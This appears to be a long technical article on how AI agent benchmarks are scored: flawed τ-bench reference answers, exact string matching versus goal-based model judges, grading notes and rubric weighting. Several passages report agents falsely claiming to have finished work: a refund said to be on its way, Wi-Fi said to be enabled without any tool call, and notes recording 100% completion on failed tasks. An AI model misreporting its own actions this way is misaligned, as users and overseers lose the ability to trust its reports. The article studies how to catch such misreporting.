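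The first row shows how a wrong reference answer causes both errors. The airline's policy allows a certificate for a delay only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. An agent that follows the policy sends nothing, so its database differs from the reference and it fails. An agent that breaks the policy by sending a $150 certificate passes, so a team that used this task to choose between the two would choose the wrong agent.

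In the last two rows, the recorded answer is acceptable, but so is another. As in J-tau, Cuadron and colleagues added detail to many task instructions, because they judged that 31 airline and 53 retail instructions lacked it. In other tasks they kept the choice open and listed several action sequences, any of which counts as correct. Keeping the choice open is closer to how customers behave, but whoever writes the list has to think of every acceptable outcome.

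The number of airline tasks that always gave the wrong verdict is probably lower than the 24 corrections suggest. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the errors limited scores to roughly 70% on airline tasks and around 92% on retail tasks. The airline limit corresponds to about 15 tasks that a correct agent could not pass. Some corrections should not affect a comparison of final databases. For example, one removes an unnecessary calculator call, and another allows the agent to cancel two separate orders in either sequence.

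At least one correction is open to argument. A customer says that someone has already approved a cancellation by phone. The original reference only looks up the customer and the booking, while the corrected version also cancels the booking. Cuadron and colleagues justify this change by the airline's policy. Many companies would not want an agent to cancel a booking because of an unverified claim, and a reviewer with that view would have kept the original. Audits involve judgement too, so a second person needs to check their corrections.

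The checklist had missed these errors. Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench the point for verified reference answers because Yao and colleagues' paper described a manual check. The point recorded that a check had taken place, but someone had to work through the tasks again to find the errors.

### What the corrections did to the scores

Cuadron and colleagues released the corrected tasks as τ-Bench Verified and ran three models on both versions. The scores are averages over three runs, without the safeguards their paper proposes.

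| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 came last of the three on the original airline tasks but first on the corrected ones, 20 points ahead of Qwen3. With only 50 tasks, the original differences of two to six points were too small to mean much, so the corrections revealed a difference that the faulty tasks had hidden more than they reversed a ranking. The retail scores changed far less, as expected, because a smaller share of those tasks was corrected.

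Removing false fails explains only part of the improvement. The corrected version also gives the simulated user fuller instructions, and a customer who states clearly what they want is easier to serve. The table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the fuller instructions and how much from the corrected answers.

HAL removes the faulty tasks instead of repairing them. On its page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, HAL warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, the same number that Cuadron and colleagues corrected, and links to their paper. The companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps the other 26 tasks and lists problems including values of the wrong data type, wrong passenger details, answers that contradict the policy, and past dates that make the request impossible. Among 13 agents, the highest score rises from 58.8% on all 50 tasks to 83.1% on the 26, and the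 mean rises from 44% to 62%.

Removing faulty tasks is quicker than repairing them and can't introduce new mistakes into the reference answers. But it leaves so few tasks that each counts for almost four percentage points, and it changes the mix of tasks. The faulty tasks seem likely to have been the more complicated ones, because complicated tasks offer more chances for error. If so, part of the rise from 44% to 62% reflects an easier test.

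τ²-bench added the telecom tasks but reused the airline and retail ones, where Cuadron and colleagues found the same errors. Amazon then produced τ²-BenchVerified, an audit that Sierra credits in particular for the corrections in τ³-bench, along with changes proposed by outside developers, several of them from Anthropic. Sierra's announcement gives no scores from before and after the corrections, so the figures for τ-Bench Verified remain the best guide to how much the corrections change scores. Those figures shouldn't be applied directly to τ³-bench, whose tasks include further changes.

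### Repairing the rules or replacing them

After finding such errors, WebArena's auditors rebuilt the coded checks instead of asking a model for the verdict. *WebArena Verified* describes their review, which covered all 812 tasks and kept the original websites. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* site confirms that the new version removes both the model judge and substring matching.

The agent now returns its answer in a fixed JSON format that labels each part, and the code compares values by type. If the code treats an answer as a duration, for example, it can convert "2h58min" and "178 minutes" to the same number, so the programmer no longer has to anticipate each way of writing it. The format also includes a status code that lets the agent report explicitly that a task is impossible, which the code can distinguish from an empty reply. For tasks that change a site, the code checks the site's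 stored data. The code can also work from a recording of the network traffic, without a running copy of the websites.

The new version reduced false fails by a modest 11% or so on the one baseline agent that the auditors evaluated. Their abstract gives no matching figure for false passes. The fixed format can also fail an agent that finds the right answer but returns it in the wrong structure. This matters little for a web benchmark, but it matters more for a customer-service agent, which has to answer in sentences.

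The main argument for repairing a fixed rule is that the error has a definite location. In CORE-Bench, the maintainers could add a minimum tolerance to the prediction interval, re-score every saved answer and be sure that the same mistake would not return. In τ-bench, replacing one item number corrects the exchange task for every later attempt. With a model judge, a new sentence in the instructions may correct one verdict and change others, so the team has to recheck the judge's accuracy after every revision.

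Finding the errors takes a lot of work, however. Reviewers checked 812 tasks for WebArena Verified and 165 for τ-Bench Verified, and they had to know the policy and the data well enough to work out the right result for each one. A team can save some of this work by starting with the tasks that a capable agent repeatedly fails. This doesn't find tasks that an empty reply can pass, so the team also needs to run trivial agents and read some of the transcripts that passed.

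Audits also come late. Sierra released τ-bench in June 2024, Cuadron and colleagues published their corrections in December 2025, and τ³-bench followed in March 2026. Meanwhile, developers were using the faulty tasks. Zhu and colleagues' survey, for example, lists τ-bench among the benchmarks in Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A repair lasts only as long as the environment stays the same. A corrected reference answer in τ-bench's simulated database will remain correct, but a check on a live website may break again with the next redesign. Kapoor points out that each repair also makes older scores harder to compare with new ones. Re-scoring saved sessions solves this only if the repair left the instructions unchanged; otherwise, the team has to run the sessions again.

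## Why can goal-based judgement replace exact string matching?

Even after a fixed rule is repaired, the code still compares the agent's answer with one that the task's author recorded. An alternative is to check whether the agent achieved what the user wanted. We can justify this approach, and identify when an exact string is the better choice, by reasoning about sets of answers.

### One string and many acceptable answers

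Most tasks have more than one acceptable result. Let *A* be the set of acceptable results and *E* the set an evaluator accepts. A false fail is a result in *A* but not in *E*, and a false pass is a result in *E* but not in *A*. An evaluator makes no errors when *E* = *A*.

With an exact string match, *E* contains only the reference answer. If the reference is correct, the rule produces no false passes, but it fails every other member of *A*. For an answer in ordinary sentences, *A* is practically unlimited, because the agent can reorder the words, add a reason or repeat the question. Even if the author adds ten more strings to *E*, agents will still give answers in *A* that are missing from *E*.

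A condition can describe the whole set without listing its members. "The reply gives Acadia National Park as the answer" covers every acceptable wording, and "the customer holds a seat on the flight she chose" covers every way of making the booking. A goal stated this way can therefore have *E* = *A*, which is possible for a single string only if *A* has one member.

A condition can avoid both kinds of error only if the judge correctly decides whether each session meets it. Code can test some conditions almost without error, such as whether two databases match. When the condition concerns the meaning of a sentence, a model or a person usually has to decide.

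### The Acadia example

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared expert verdicts on 1,302 web agent sessions with those of fixed rules and model judges. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent replied with a full sentence naming Portland and Acadia National Park, but the rule marked the session as failed because it required an exact match with "Acadia National Park".

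The table below adds four invented replies. The last column shows the verdict a goal judge would give if it applied the condition correctly, which a real judge may not always do.

| Agent's reply | Right verdict | Exact match | Substring match | Goal judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Acadia National Park" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "The closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park" | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
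| "Acadia, up the coast from Portland" | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "The closest one is not Acadia National Park" | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| "Either Acadia National Park or Shenandoah National Park" | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Exact matching correctly rejects the negated reply, but only because it rejects every full sentence. Substring matching correctly passes the original answer but also passes the negated reply, so it replaces false fails with false passes. No choice of substring gets all five replies right. The goal judge can, because it evaluates what each reply asserts about the park.

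Fixed rules often make this kind of error. Across five web benchmarks, the official rules passed only 56% of the sessions that Lù and colleagues' experts considered successful. In a more recent audit, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on GPT 5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks under four set-ups and reviewed every session that the rules had failed. They accepted equivalent formats, harmless extra text and lists in a different order where the task hadn't specified one. The review recovered 9 to 14 successes per set-up, which raised the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The original rules had passed only 75% to 84% of the sessions counted as successful after the review.

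Not all of these false failures came from differences in wording. Some agents had changed the website correctly in a way the final rule did not detect, and others had reached a valid result but ended the session with an incompatible command. The reviewers did not recheck the passes, so the corrected scores may still include false passes.

Replacing string matching can lower scores as well as raise them. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents an agent that operates browsers, desktops and phones, replaced WebArena's string rules with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. It counts 176 tasks with substring rules and 45 with exact matching, so the change made judging stricter for more tasks than it made it more lenient. It also corrected 71 faulty tasks. The agent scored 69.6% with the corrections and 67.4% without them, but both figures come from model judges, so they don't show how changing the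 evaluator affected the score. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web chores, kept WebArena's original mix of exact, substring and model-scored matching.

### What a goal judge receives

The instructions for a goal judge must include a stated goal, the transcript, evidence of the end state, a question and a prescribed form for the verdict. Strands Agents' *Goal success rate evaluator*, part of a toolkit for building and testing agents, is a compact example. Its judge receives a list of the tools the agent could use and the complete record of messages and tool executions. The judge assesses whether the agent had helped the user achieve all their goals by the end of the session. It gives step-by-step reasoning and answers "Yes" (1.0) or "No" (0.0).

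The documentation gives the example of a user who wants to book a flight from New York to Los Angeles for next Monday. In one session, the agent searches, shows the options, books the selected flight and gives a confirmation number. This session scores 1. In another, the agent searches, shows the options and finishes with "Here are available flights. Would you like me to book one?" This session scores 0 because no booking exists, but a check for words such as "flight" and "available" would have passed it.

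The score of 0 is correct because the goal wasn't met, but it doesn't show that the agent did anything wrong. Many companies would want an agent to ask before spending a customer's money. If the test sends one message and then stops, as the sample code in the documentation does, an agent that asks first can never pass. A goal judge therefore needs sessions in which a real or simulated user keeps answering until the task is finished or clearly stuck.

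Strands Agents' judge also has no direct access to the airline's database, so its only evidence of the end state is the tool results in the transcript. A confirmation number is good evidence if a booking tool returned it, but not if it appears only in the agent's closing message. A developer with access to the database can add the relevant records to the judge's instructions.

### When nobody wrote the goal down

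A company reviewing real conversations usually has no written goal to give the judge. In its basic mode, the Strands evaluator has the judge infer the user's goals from the conversation, including implicit ones, then decide whether the agent met them. Because a single judgement covers both steps, a "No" can mean that the agent failed or that the judge misread what the user wanted. The developer has to read the judge's reasoning to find out which.

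*OnGoal* (2025), an interface that helps people keep track of long conversations with a chatbot, separates identifying the user's goals from checking replies against them. A model independent of the chatbot extracts questions, requests, offers and suggestions from each user message and merges similar goals. It then labels each goal as confirmed, contradicted or ignored by the chatbot's reply, explains the label and picks out supporting phrases from the reply. *OnGoal* checks individual replies rather than whole sessions, but the same separation would let a developer correct a misread goal before anyone judged a session's outcome.

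Inferring the user's goal is riskier when that goal changes during the session. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, the agent wrongly refuses, and the customer says, "Fine, just tell me when the next sale starts." A judge could infer that the customer wanted the sale date and pass the session, even though the transcript also contains the refund request that the agent should have granted.

Strands Agents (2026) added a second mode in April, in which the test's author writes explicit assertions and the judge checks the agent's behaviour against them. This makes verdicts more reproducible, but the assertions are useful only if they rule out the failures that matter. In the documentation's example, about a flight to Paris, the agent must confirm the destination, confirm the date and provide "a booking confirmation or next steps". An agent that confirmed both details, showed some flights and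 offered to book one could pass all three assertions without booking anything, because the offer could count as "next steps". The documentation gives an equivalent session a score of 0 in the basic mode.

### Grading notes as subgoals

Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, break the goal into *grading notes*, short statements in ordinary language of what the agent should do or tell the user. "Agent should enable Wifi" is one. A model judge considers each note separately, with the user's task, the transcript and the agent's replies in front of it, and marks the note complete or incomplete. The judge does this several times for each note, and the majority decides. If a session has *n* notes and *zⱼ* is 1 when the judge marks note *j* complete and 0 otherwise, then

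progress = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *zₙ*) / *n*.

A developer who wants a single verdict can count the session as successful only when progress is 1.

Under its instructions, the judge must ignore style, grammar and punctuation, and must not accept words in place of actions. If a note depends on a tool that wasn't available, or the transcript shows no relevant tool call, the judge must mark the note incomplete, even if the agent's reply is convincing. An agent that only says it has switched on the Wi-Fi should therefore fail.

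Splitting the goal also helps to locate failures, which a single verdict on the whole session wouldn't do. Chong and colleagues ran one τ²-bench airline task 20 times with the same agent. Half the sessions reached a progress of 0.6 and another 35% reached 0.4. The agent had trouble satisfying the note "Agent should cancel reservation K1NW8N." In one session the researchers examined, it didn't cancel the existing flight because it hadn't checked the flight's details.

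However, some notes prescribe the agent's steps. For ToolSandbox, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as sending messages and setting reminders, Chong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 convert the benchmark's milestones into notes, then revised them by hand. For a task about yesterday's reminder, the notes require the agent to call `get_current_timestamp` and then `search_reminder` before giving the text of the reminder. An agent that already knew the date and skipped the first call would lose marks, even if it found the right reminder and gave the user the correct answer. Such notes have the same problem as exact string matching, because they give full marks to only one sequence of tool calls.

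Small judging errors also compound under a strict pass mark. If a judge correctly recognises each completed note 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it marks all five notes of a successful session complete only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Majority voting reduces errors that vary between attempts, but not errors the judge makes every time. In small checks of 27 to 42 notes, kappa between the judge and a human rater ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. Chong and colleagues counted notes that the rater labelled "ambiguous" as agreement, so these figures somewhat overstate agreement.

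They also compared their framework with τ²-bench's own scoring on the same 21 airline tasks. Under the original scoring, Mistral Nemo, as the agent, succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 43% of tasks. Under grading notes, it did so on 86% of tasks with a simulated expert user and 38% with a simulated novice. Only the simulated user differs between the two grading-note results, so the new evaluator alone can't explain the gap from the original scoring.

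### A model in place of the database

Grading notes don't require access to the agent's environment. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) wanted to keep the comparison of end states but avoid the work of building a database and tools. They point out that AppWorld took about 100,000 lines of code and 14 months. Their method, developed at PayPal and called Proxy State-Based Evaluation, has a language model reconstruct what the database would contain.

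Each test begins with a *scenario*, a file that lists the user's goal, the facts the user knows, the initial contents of the accounts, the expected final state and the agent's expected behaviour. For example, if a customer with a balance of $450 and a valid bank card wants to add $100, the expected final balance is $550. When the agent calls the account tool, a model writes the reply in place of a real account system, using the scenario and the current reconstructed state.

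Another model, the *state tracker*, then reads the whole session so far and writes out the new state. A lookup leaves the state unchanged, and a request to add money changes the balance only if the tool's reply reports success. Because the tracker rereads the full history each time, an error in one update doesn't necessarily carry over into the next. At the end, a model judge compares the final state and the transcript with the scenario. The judge decides whether the agent completed the goal and, if not, whether the user's error or the agent's error prevented it.

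This design catches false claims of completion. If the agent says it has added $100 without calling the tool, the tracked balance should stay at $450 and the session should fail. The design also accepts any sequence of calls that leads to a balance of $550. Unlike the database comparison in τ-bench, it depends on models to simulate the tools, record the state and compare the result.

Chuang and colleagues wrote 208 scenarios about shopping and account management, used 157 for training, and ran each of the other 51 ten times as tests. The simulated tools invented unsupported information in 1.33% of cases, and the simulated user contradicted its instructions in 0.67%. Using a weaker model, GPT-4o, as the tracker raised the tools' rate to 3.61%. Deleting facts from the scenarios also raised the rates, because the models made up the missing details. The method therefore reduces programming work,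 but the scenarios have to be written carefully.

### What "over 90% agreement" means

The abstract of the PayPal paper reports that human and model judges agree more than 90% of the time. This figure is probably the mean (90.7%) of three agreement rates from 50 conversations that two experts labelled independently. Both experts and the model judge agreed 94.7% of the time on whether the tools had invented information, 94.7% on whether the simulated user had, and 82.7% on goal completion, which is the relevant rate for judging whether a session succeeded.

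That figure may understate how well the judge did, because a disagreement between the two experts also lowers it. But its exact meaning is uncertain, because a share of 50 conversations would have to be a multiple of 2%. 82.7% matches 124 out of 150, which would fit an average over the three possible pairs of raters.

Chuang and colleagues give no chance-corrected figure for the judge, but we can illustrate how much difference the correction could make by assuming that each rater marks 80% of sessions as completed.

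| Reading of the agreement figure | Observed | Expected by chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree, at the headline level | 90% | 68% | 0.69 |
| All three raters agree on goal completion | 82.7% | 52% | 0.64 |
| Average pair of raters agrees on goal completion | 82.7% | 68% | 0.46 |

Chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 for two raters and 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52 for three. The corrected column uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa. The judge's agreement on goal completion could be good or only moderate, depending on the reading. With 50 conversations, even the observed percentage is imprecise.

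The two figures of 94.7% are weaker evidence than they look. When inventions are rare, a judge that never reported one would agree with the experts almost every time. The simulator error rates also came from a second model judge, and the raters disagreed on 5.3% of labels, about four times the 1.33% the judge was supposed to measure. The simulators may well be reliable, but these checks are too coarse to confirm error rates that low.

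When Chuang and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge but kept GPT-5 for the simulators and the tracker, the scores of five agents fell by 5 to 12 percentage points. GPT-5's score as an agent fell from 85.8% to 75.8%. The ranking of the five agents stayed the same, even when Gemini also replaced GPT-5 in the simulators and the tracker. A team can therefore trust this kind of evaluation more for ranking agents than for estimating what share of its tasks an agent completes.

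### When the string should stay

A goal judge can't replace exact string matching if the goal is ambiguous. The Strands documentation lists ambiguous goals as a known problem and recommends clearer test descriptions. Without them, the judge's interpretation of the goal may change from one run to the next.

Goals often leave unclear whether a lucky guess counts as success. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant can turn an incomplete scientific request into a full specification by asking questions. It uses a model judge with expert-written criteria instead of exact string matching, because correct results vary in wording and in the course of the conversation. A user might ask for a simulation of flow around a cylinder without giving the Reynolds number, which helps determine whether the flow is smooth or turbulent. An assistant that picks the intended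 value without asking produces a correct specification, but the user never agreed to that value. The benchmark therefore reports the share of correct specifications and, separately, the share in which the assistant also settled every missing point with the user. Every model tested scored lower on the stricter measure. If the goal is only to "produce a correct specification", the judge has no basis for distinguishing a lucky guess from a value the user agreed to.

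Exact string matching is also better when the exact value matters. If a refund must be $41.64 or a telephone number must be +10293847563, only one value is correct, and a string can specify it completely. A model judge can't improve on an exact match here, but it can add errors by overlooking a changed digit. WebArena's judge accepted a wrong travel time in this way, although Zhou and colleagues had reported nearly perfect results for GPT-4 on this kind of comparison.

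Exact checks are also needed for formats that another program reads. "11 December 2026" and "2026-12-11" mean the same thing, but a booking system may accept only the second. A judge told to ignore style and punctuation would pass both. If the value appears inside a sentence, code can extract it and check it exactly, and a goal judge can decide whether the sentence affirms or denies it.

Replacing exact string matching with goal-based judgement is least safe when the judge sees only the agent's own account. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row, but wrote in its reasoning that this was the right one. A judge without the screenshots could not check the layout, and it passed the session. None of the model judges they tested exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30%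 of the sessions each judge passed had actually failed.

Gan and colleagues guarded against this by ranking the evidence. Their reviewers relied first on the state of the website, then on screenshots, the results of actions and the final answer. They used the agent's running notes only to find places worth checking. In 7 of 102 failed sessions, the agent had recorded 100% completion in its notes. In a task about a February sales report, the agent entered the right dates and recorded substantial progress, but never ran the report.

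Chong and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can't verify a database change that leaves no trace in the transcript. For example, a judge reading only the transcripts, even complete ones, could not have noticed that τ³-bench's original banking database was losing some of the agents' reports.

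## How is a rubric written and scored?

Chong and colleagues' grading notes are a simple rubric with equally weighted yes/no items. Other rubrics give some criteria more weight, score criteria on a scale or subtract points for mistakes.

### What a rubric adds to a single verdict

One benefit of a rubric is that it can give partial credit. Anthropic compares a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund with one that fails immediately. Both fail a test of whether the goal was met, so a developer whose agent improved from failing immediately to failing only at the refund would see no change in the score.

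A rubric locates an agent's failures, as grading notes do, and can also help diagnose the judge. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit for rubric scoring. In the paper, two models graded research reports against 931 expert-written criteria. They disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis and 14% to 15% of those about enumeration and depth. One overall verdict per report would not have shown which judgements were unreliable.

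A rubric can cover qualities that the end state doesn't show. Anthropic's example of a refund test checks the database for a processed refund and a resolved ticket. It also uses a model to judge whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on the policy it had looked up.

### Writing the criteria

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) includes a prompt for writing medical rubrics that requires each criterion to be binary (a clear yes or no), atomic (about one thing), independent of the others and specific to the case. "Response is accurate AND complete" is not atomic, so a judge has no good way to score a response that is accurate but incomplete.

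Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit accepts ordered scales and unordered categories as well as yes/no criteria. They tested one judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels. It matched the label for factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion, 87% of the time. On four criteria with scales, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it chose the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time, but was within one step in 85% to 93% of cases. Exact-match figures make scales look worse than they are, because scales allow more near misses, which count as errors. On a version of kappa that penalises near misses less, naturalness scored 0.72 and factual accuracy 0.64. The test included only one yes/no criterion, so it doesn't prove that either format is more reliable. The practical advantage of yes/no criteria is that nobody has to decide afterwards whether a 3 out of 5 counts as success.

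Criteria can be the same for every task or specific to one. Shared criteria take less writing and allow comparisons between tasks, while specific ones can name the facts a correct session must contain. Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,712 specific criteria for the 452 spoken conversations in *Audio MultiChallenge*, nearly four for each. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, combines the two types in rubrics of 30 yes/no criteria. The shared criteria cover matters such as safety and communication, and physicians write the rest for each case. In a pilot, shorter rubrics missed core content and longer ones spread the score over minor details.

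Shared criteria often start out vague. *CoReflect* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to find recurring patterns in a judge's explanations and rewrite the rubric to address them. In one conversation, the user asked for results in a table, and the assistant complied but later went back to ordinary paragraphs. The original criterion covered only general formatting, so the model added a check that the assistant keeps to the structure the user requested. After two rounds of rewriting, agreement between the judge and human raters rose from a weighted kappa of 0.44 to 0.59. Because the raters and the judge used the same rewritten rubric, the improvement shows that the wording became easier to apply consistently, but not that the new criteria are closer to what users care about.

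A developer can test a rubric before running any agent. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which evaluates agents that summarise clinical research, sends every criterion to the judge with an empty answer and requires the verdict "not met". The same test would have exposed the τ-bench tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

### One call or many, and the option to say "unknown"

When a judge scores several qualities at once, its score for one may affect the others, so a polite reply might get a higher mark for accuracy. To reduce this risk, Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call, and Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each dimension. Separate calls raise the cost, because three judges each scoring 30 criteria make 90 calls per session.

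*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, grades each plan against the whole rubric in one call. Its judge lists only the items that the plan fails, with quoted evidence for each. On 190 verdicts also made by four human planners, the judge's kappa was 0.54, compared with a mean of 0.43 for the experts. A single call can therefore work about as well as a person, at least where experts agree only moderately. This format is biased in the plan's favor, because the plan gets credit for any missing requirement that the judge overlooks. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) also uses one call for rubrics of 16 to 77 criteria, but requires an explicit score and a short reason for every criterion, so an omission is visible.

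When the judge lacks the evidence to decide, Anthropic advises letting it answer "Unknown" so that it doesn't invent a reason for a verdict. The developer then has to choose how to score an unknown. Suppose that "the agent issued the refund" carries half the weight of a rubric, the judge can't see the payment records, and the agent met every other criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit can skip the criterion, which gives a score of 1.0, or count it as zero, which gives 0.5. Skipping is harmless for a minor criterion, but here it would give full marks to a session that may have failed, so it would be better to leave the session unscored until someone supplies the records. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for sports and health coaching, similarly leaves an answer unscored when one of its three judges returns no valid decision, and it reports what share of the 809 items has a score.

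### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose a rubric for a refund session gives 2 points for finding the right order, 3 for applying the policy correctly, 4 for issuing the refund and 1 for clear writing. It subtracts 5 points if the agent claims to have done something it hasn't. (The numbers are invented.)

| Session | Weighted mean | All must pass | Points with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent issues the refund and explains it clearly | 1.00 | Pass | 1.00 |
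| The refund tool fails and the agent says so | 0.60 | Fail | 0.60 |
| The refund tool fails and the agent says the refund is on its way | 0.60 | Fail | 0.10 |

The weighted mean uses only the four positive criteria, so it gives an honest failure and a false claim the same score. The all-must-pass rule does too, but it avoids giving 60% to a session in which the customer received no money. Penalties give the two failures different scores.

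Whether a score averages the criteria or requires all of them to pass can change it considerably. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model Gosai and colleagues tested, satisfied an average of 82.5% of the criteria per conversation, but satisfied all of them in only 54.7% of conversations. The ranking of models can change too. Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning was slightly ahead of GPT-4o Audio Preview under the all-must-pass rule (26.1% against 25.4%) and slightly behind on the average (65.4% against 67.6%). Its lead under the all-must-pass rule amounts to three conversations out of 452, which is weak evidence about which model is better.

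HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of medical conversations, made points with penalties a common choice. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives the calculation:

score = (points of all criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of all positive points),

with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. Penalties reduce the numerator but leave the denominator alone, so a perfect answer always scores 1. *CLR-voyance* (2026) uses the same formula for advice on hospital patients, and gives "mentions wrong medication" as an example of a criterion worth −5.

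The size of a penalty reflects how many good qualities the fault should cancel. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, an answer can earn 10 to 12 points, depending on the question, and loses 6 for a fabricated source, which is at least half the available points. Code detects this fault by checking whether the agent retrieved the source, so a rubric can include a fixed rule.

Raising negative totals to zero gives a bad session and a disastrous one the same score. The *LLM Council* evaluation keeps negative scores for its research answers. In *MoveBench*, judges decide the safety criteria separately, and their decisions can override the points. A developer of a customer-service agent could similarly require a session to meet all of the few criteria that define success, and average its scores on the rest. Anthropic calls this kind of mixture a hybrid.

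*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and their individual verdicts fixed, changed only the weights and the grouping, and found no consistent improvement in accuracy. This suggests that fine-tuning the weights is rarely worth the effort. The paper compared only variants of weighted averaging, so the result has no bearing on whether to average at all.

### How a wrong answer earns 0.70

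*ToolTurns* scores each dialogue on five shared aspects, separately from its judgement of task success. A model judge scores each aspect in a separate call as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Suppose a user asks for the last train home. The timetable tool returns 22:40, but the agent misreads it as 23:40 and repeats that time when the user asks it to confirm.

| Aspect | Weight | What earns a high score | Score in this session |
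|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.30 | The agent uses tool results accurately | 0 |
| Consistency | 0.20 | It doesn't contradict its earlier statements | 1 |
| Relevance | 0.20 | Its tool calls suit the request | 1 |
| Efficiency | 0.20 | It makes no needless calls | 1 |
| Adaptability | 0.10 | It responds well when something goes wrong | 1 |

The total is 0.30 × 0 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.70, even though the user misses the train. These scores follow the judge's instructions, under which an agent that repeats its own misreading is consistent and one that meets no obstacle gets full marks for adaptability. If the judge considered the misreading less severe and gave 0.25 for correctness, the total would rise to 0.775.

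Giving correctness more weight would fix the score for this invented session, but not for a real one from the benchmark. A user asked about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the tool's alphabetical list of brands stopped at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini reported the problem and gave up, then did the same on both follow-up questions. It failed all three requests but scored 0.925 overall, with full marks for correctness because the tools contradicted nothing it had said. Claude Opus 4.8 tried some brand numbers that weren't on the list, told the user that the database was unreliable, and described the phone from its own knowledge. It passed all three requests but scored only 0.60 on the rubric.

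Opus was ahead only on adaptability, so changing the weights would reverse the order only if adaptability dominated the score. The fault is in the five criteria, none of which covers whether the user got what they asked for. A company that forbids answers from outside its database might still prefer GPT-5.4-mini's behaviour, and *ToolTurns* leaves open which agent acted correctly.

Rubric scores and task success disagree beyond this example. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rubric score of nine models, 0.817, but the second-lowest task success, 56.3%. In 63 dialogues it scored at least 0.9 on the rubric but failed every request. The correlation between the models' rankings on the two measures was only 0.23. That figure is imprecise with nine models, but it is far below the near-perfect correlation a developer would need to use the rubric in place of task success.

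The stated weights are also misleading about what decides the ranking. The models' average efficiency scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.70, which after weighting makes a difference of about 0.053 in the total score. Correctness has a larger weight, but its averages ranged only from 0.71 to 0.87, a weighted difference of about 0.047. An agent could therefore gain slightly more by moving from worst to best on efficiency than on correctness.

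### The Universal Verifier

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a judge from Microsoft Research that uses a rubric but gives a separate verdict on whether the agent achieved the goal. It evaluates agents that operate websites by clicking and typing, usually after a single instruction from the user. The transcript contains the agent's actions and a screenshot after each one.

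The evaluation has seven main stages:

1. A model writes a rubric from the user's request alone and checks whether the criteria depend on one another. It then gives provisional scores from the text of the agent's actions.
2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. Code keeps the most relevant few for every criterion.
3. A model extracts evidence from those screenshots, decides which conditional criteria apply and corrects any assumptions in the rubric that turned out to be wrong.
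4. A model scores the rubric again with this evidence. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the screenshot takes precedence.
5. A model looks for side effects the user didn't request, such as a product left in the shopping cart when the user only wanted to compare delivery times. This completes the *process score*.
6. A model gives the *outcome verdict*, success or failure.
7. A model locates each failure in the transcript and assigns it one of 24 types.

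Selecting screenshots separately for each criterion is meant to keep the judge from missing decisive evidence in long sessions. A judge shown only the last few screenshots can miss evidence from earlier in the session, and one shown all of them may overlook it. In one session, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the research summary the agent had opened gave 2.8%. Scoring first without the screenshots and then with them helps expose such discrepancies.

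Scoring this carefully takes many model calls. A typical session with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 calls, most of which can run in parallel. A developer can repeat the last scoring stages several times and take the median process score and the majority outcome verdict.

The process score is

*r*_proc = (points earned on applicable criteria) / (maximum points on applicable criteria).

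A criterion counts toward the process score only if it is applicable. One user asked for the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi on two given dates, or to be told if there were no flights. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for establishing that flights existed and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price, so its process score was 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no flights, the seat-price criterion would have dropped out of both the numerator and the denominator, and the same work would have scored 9/9.

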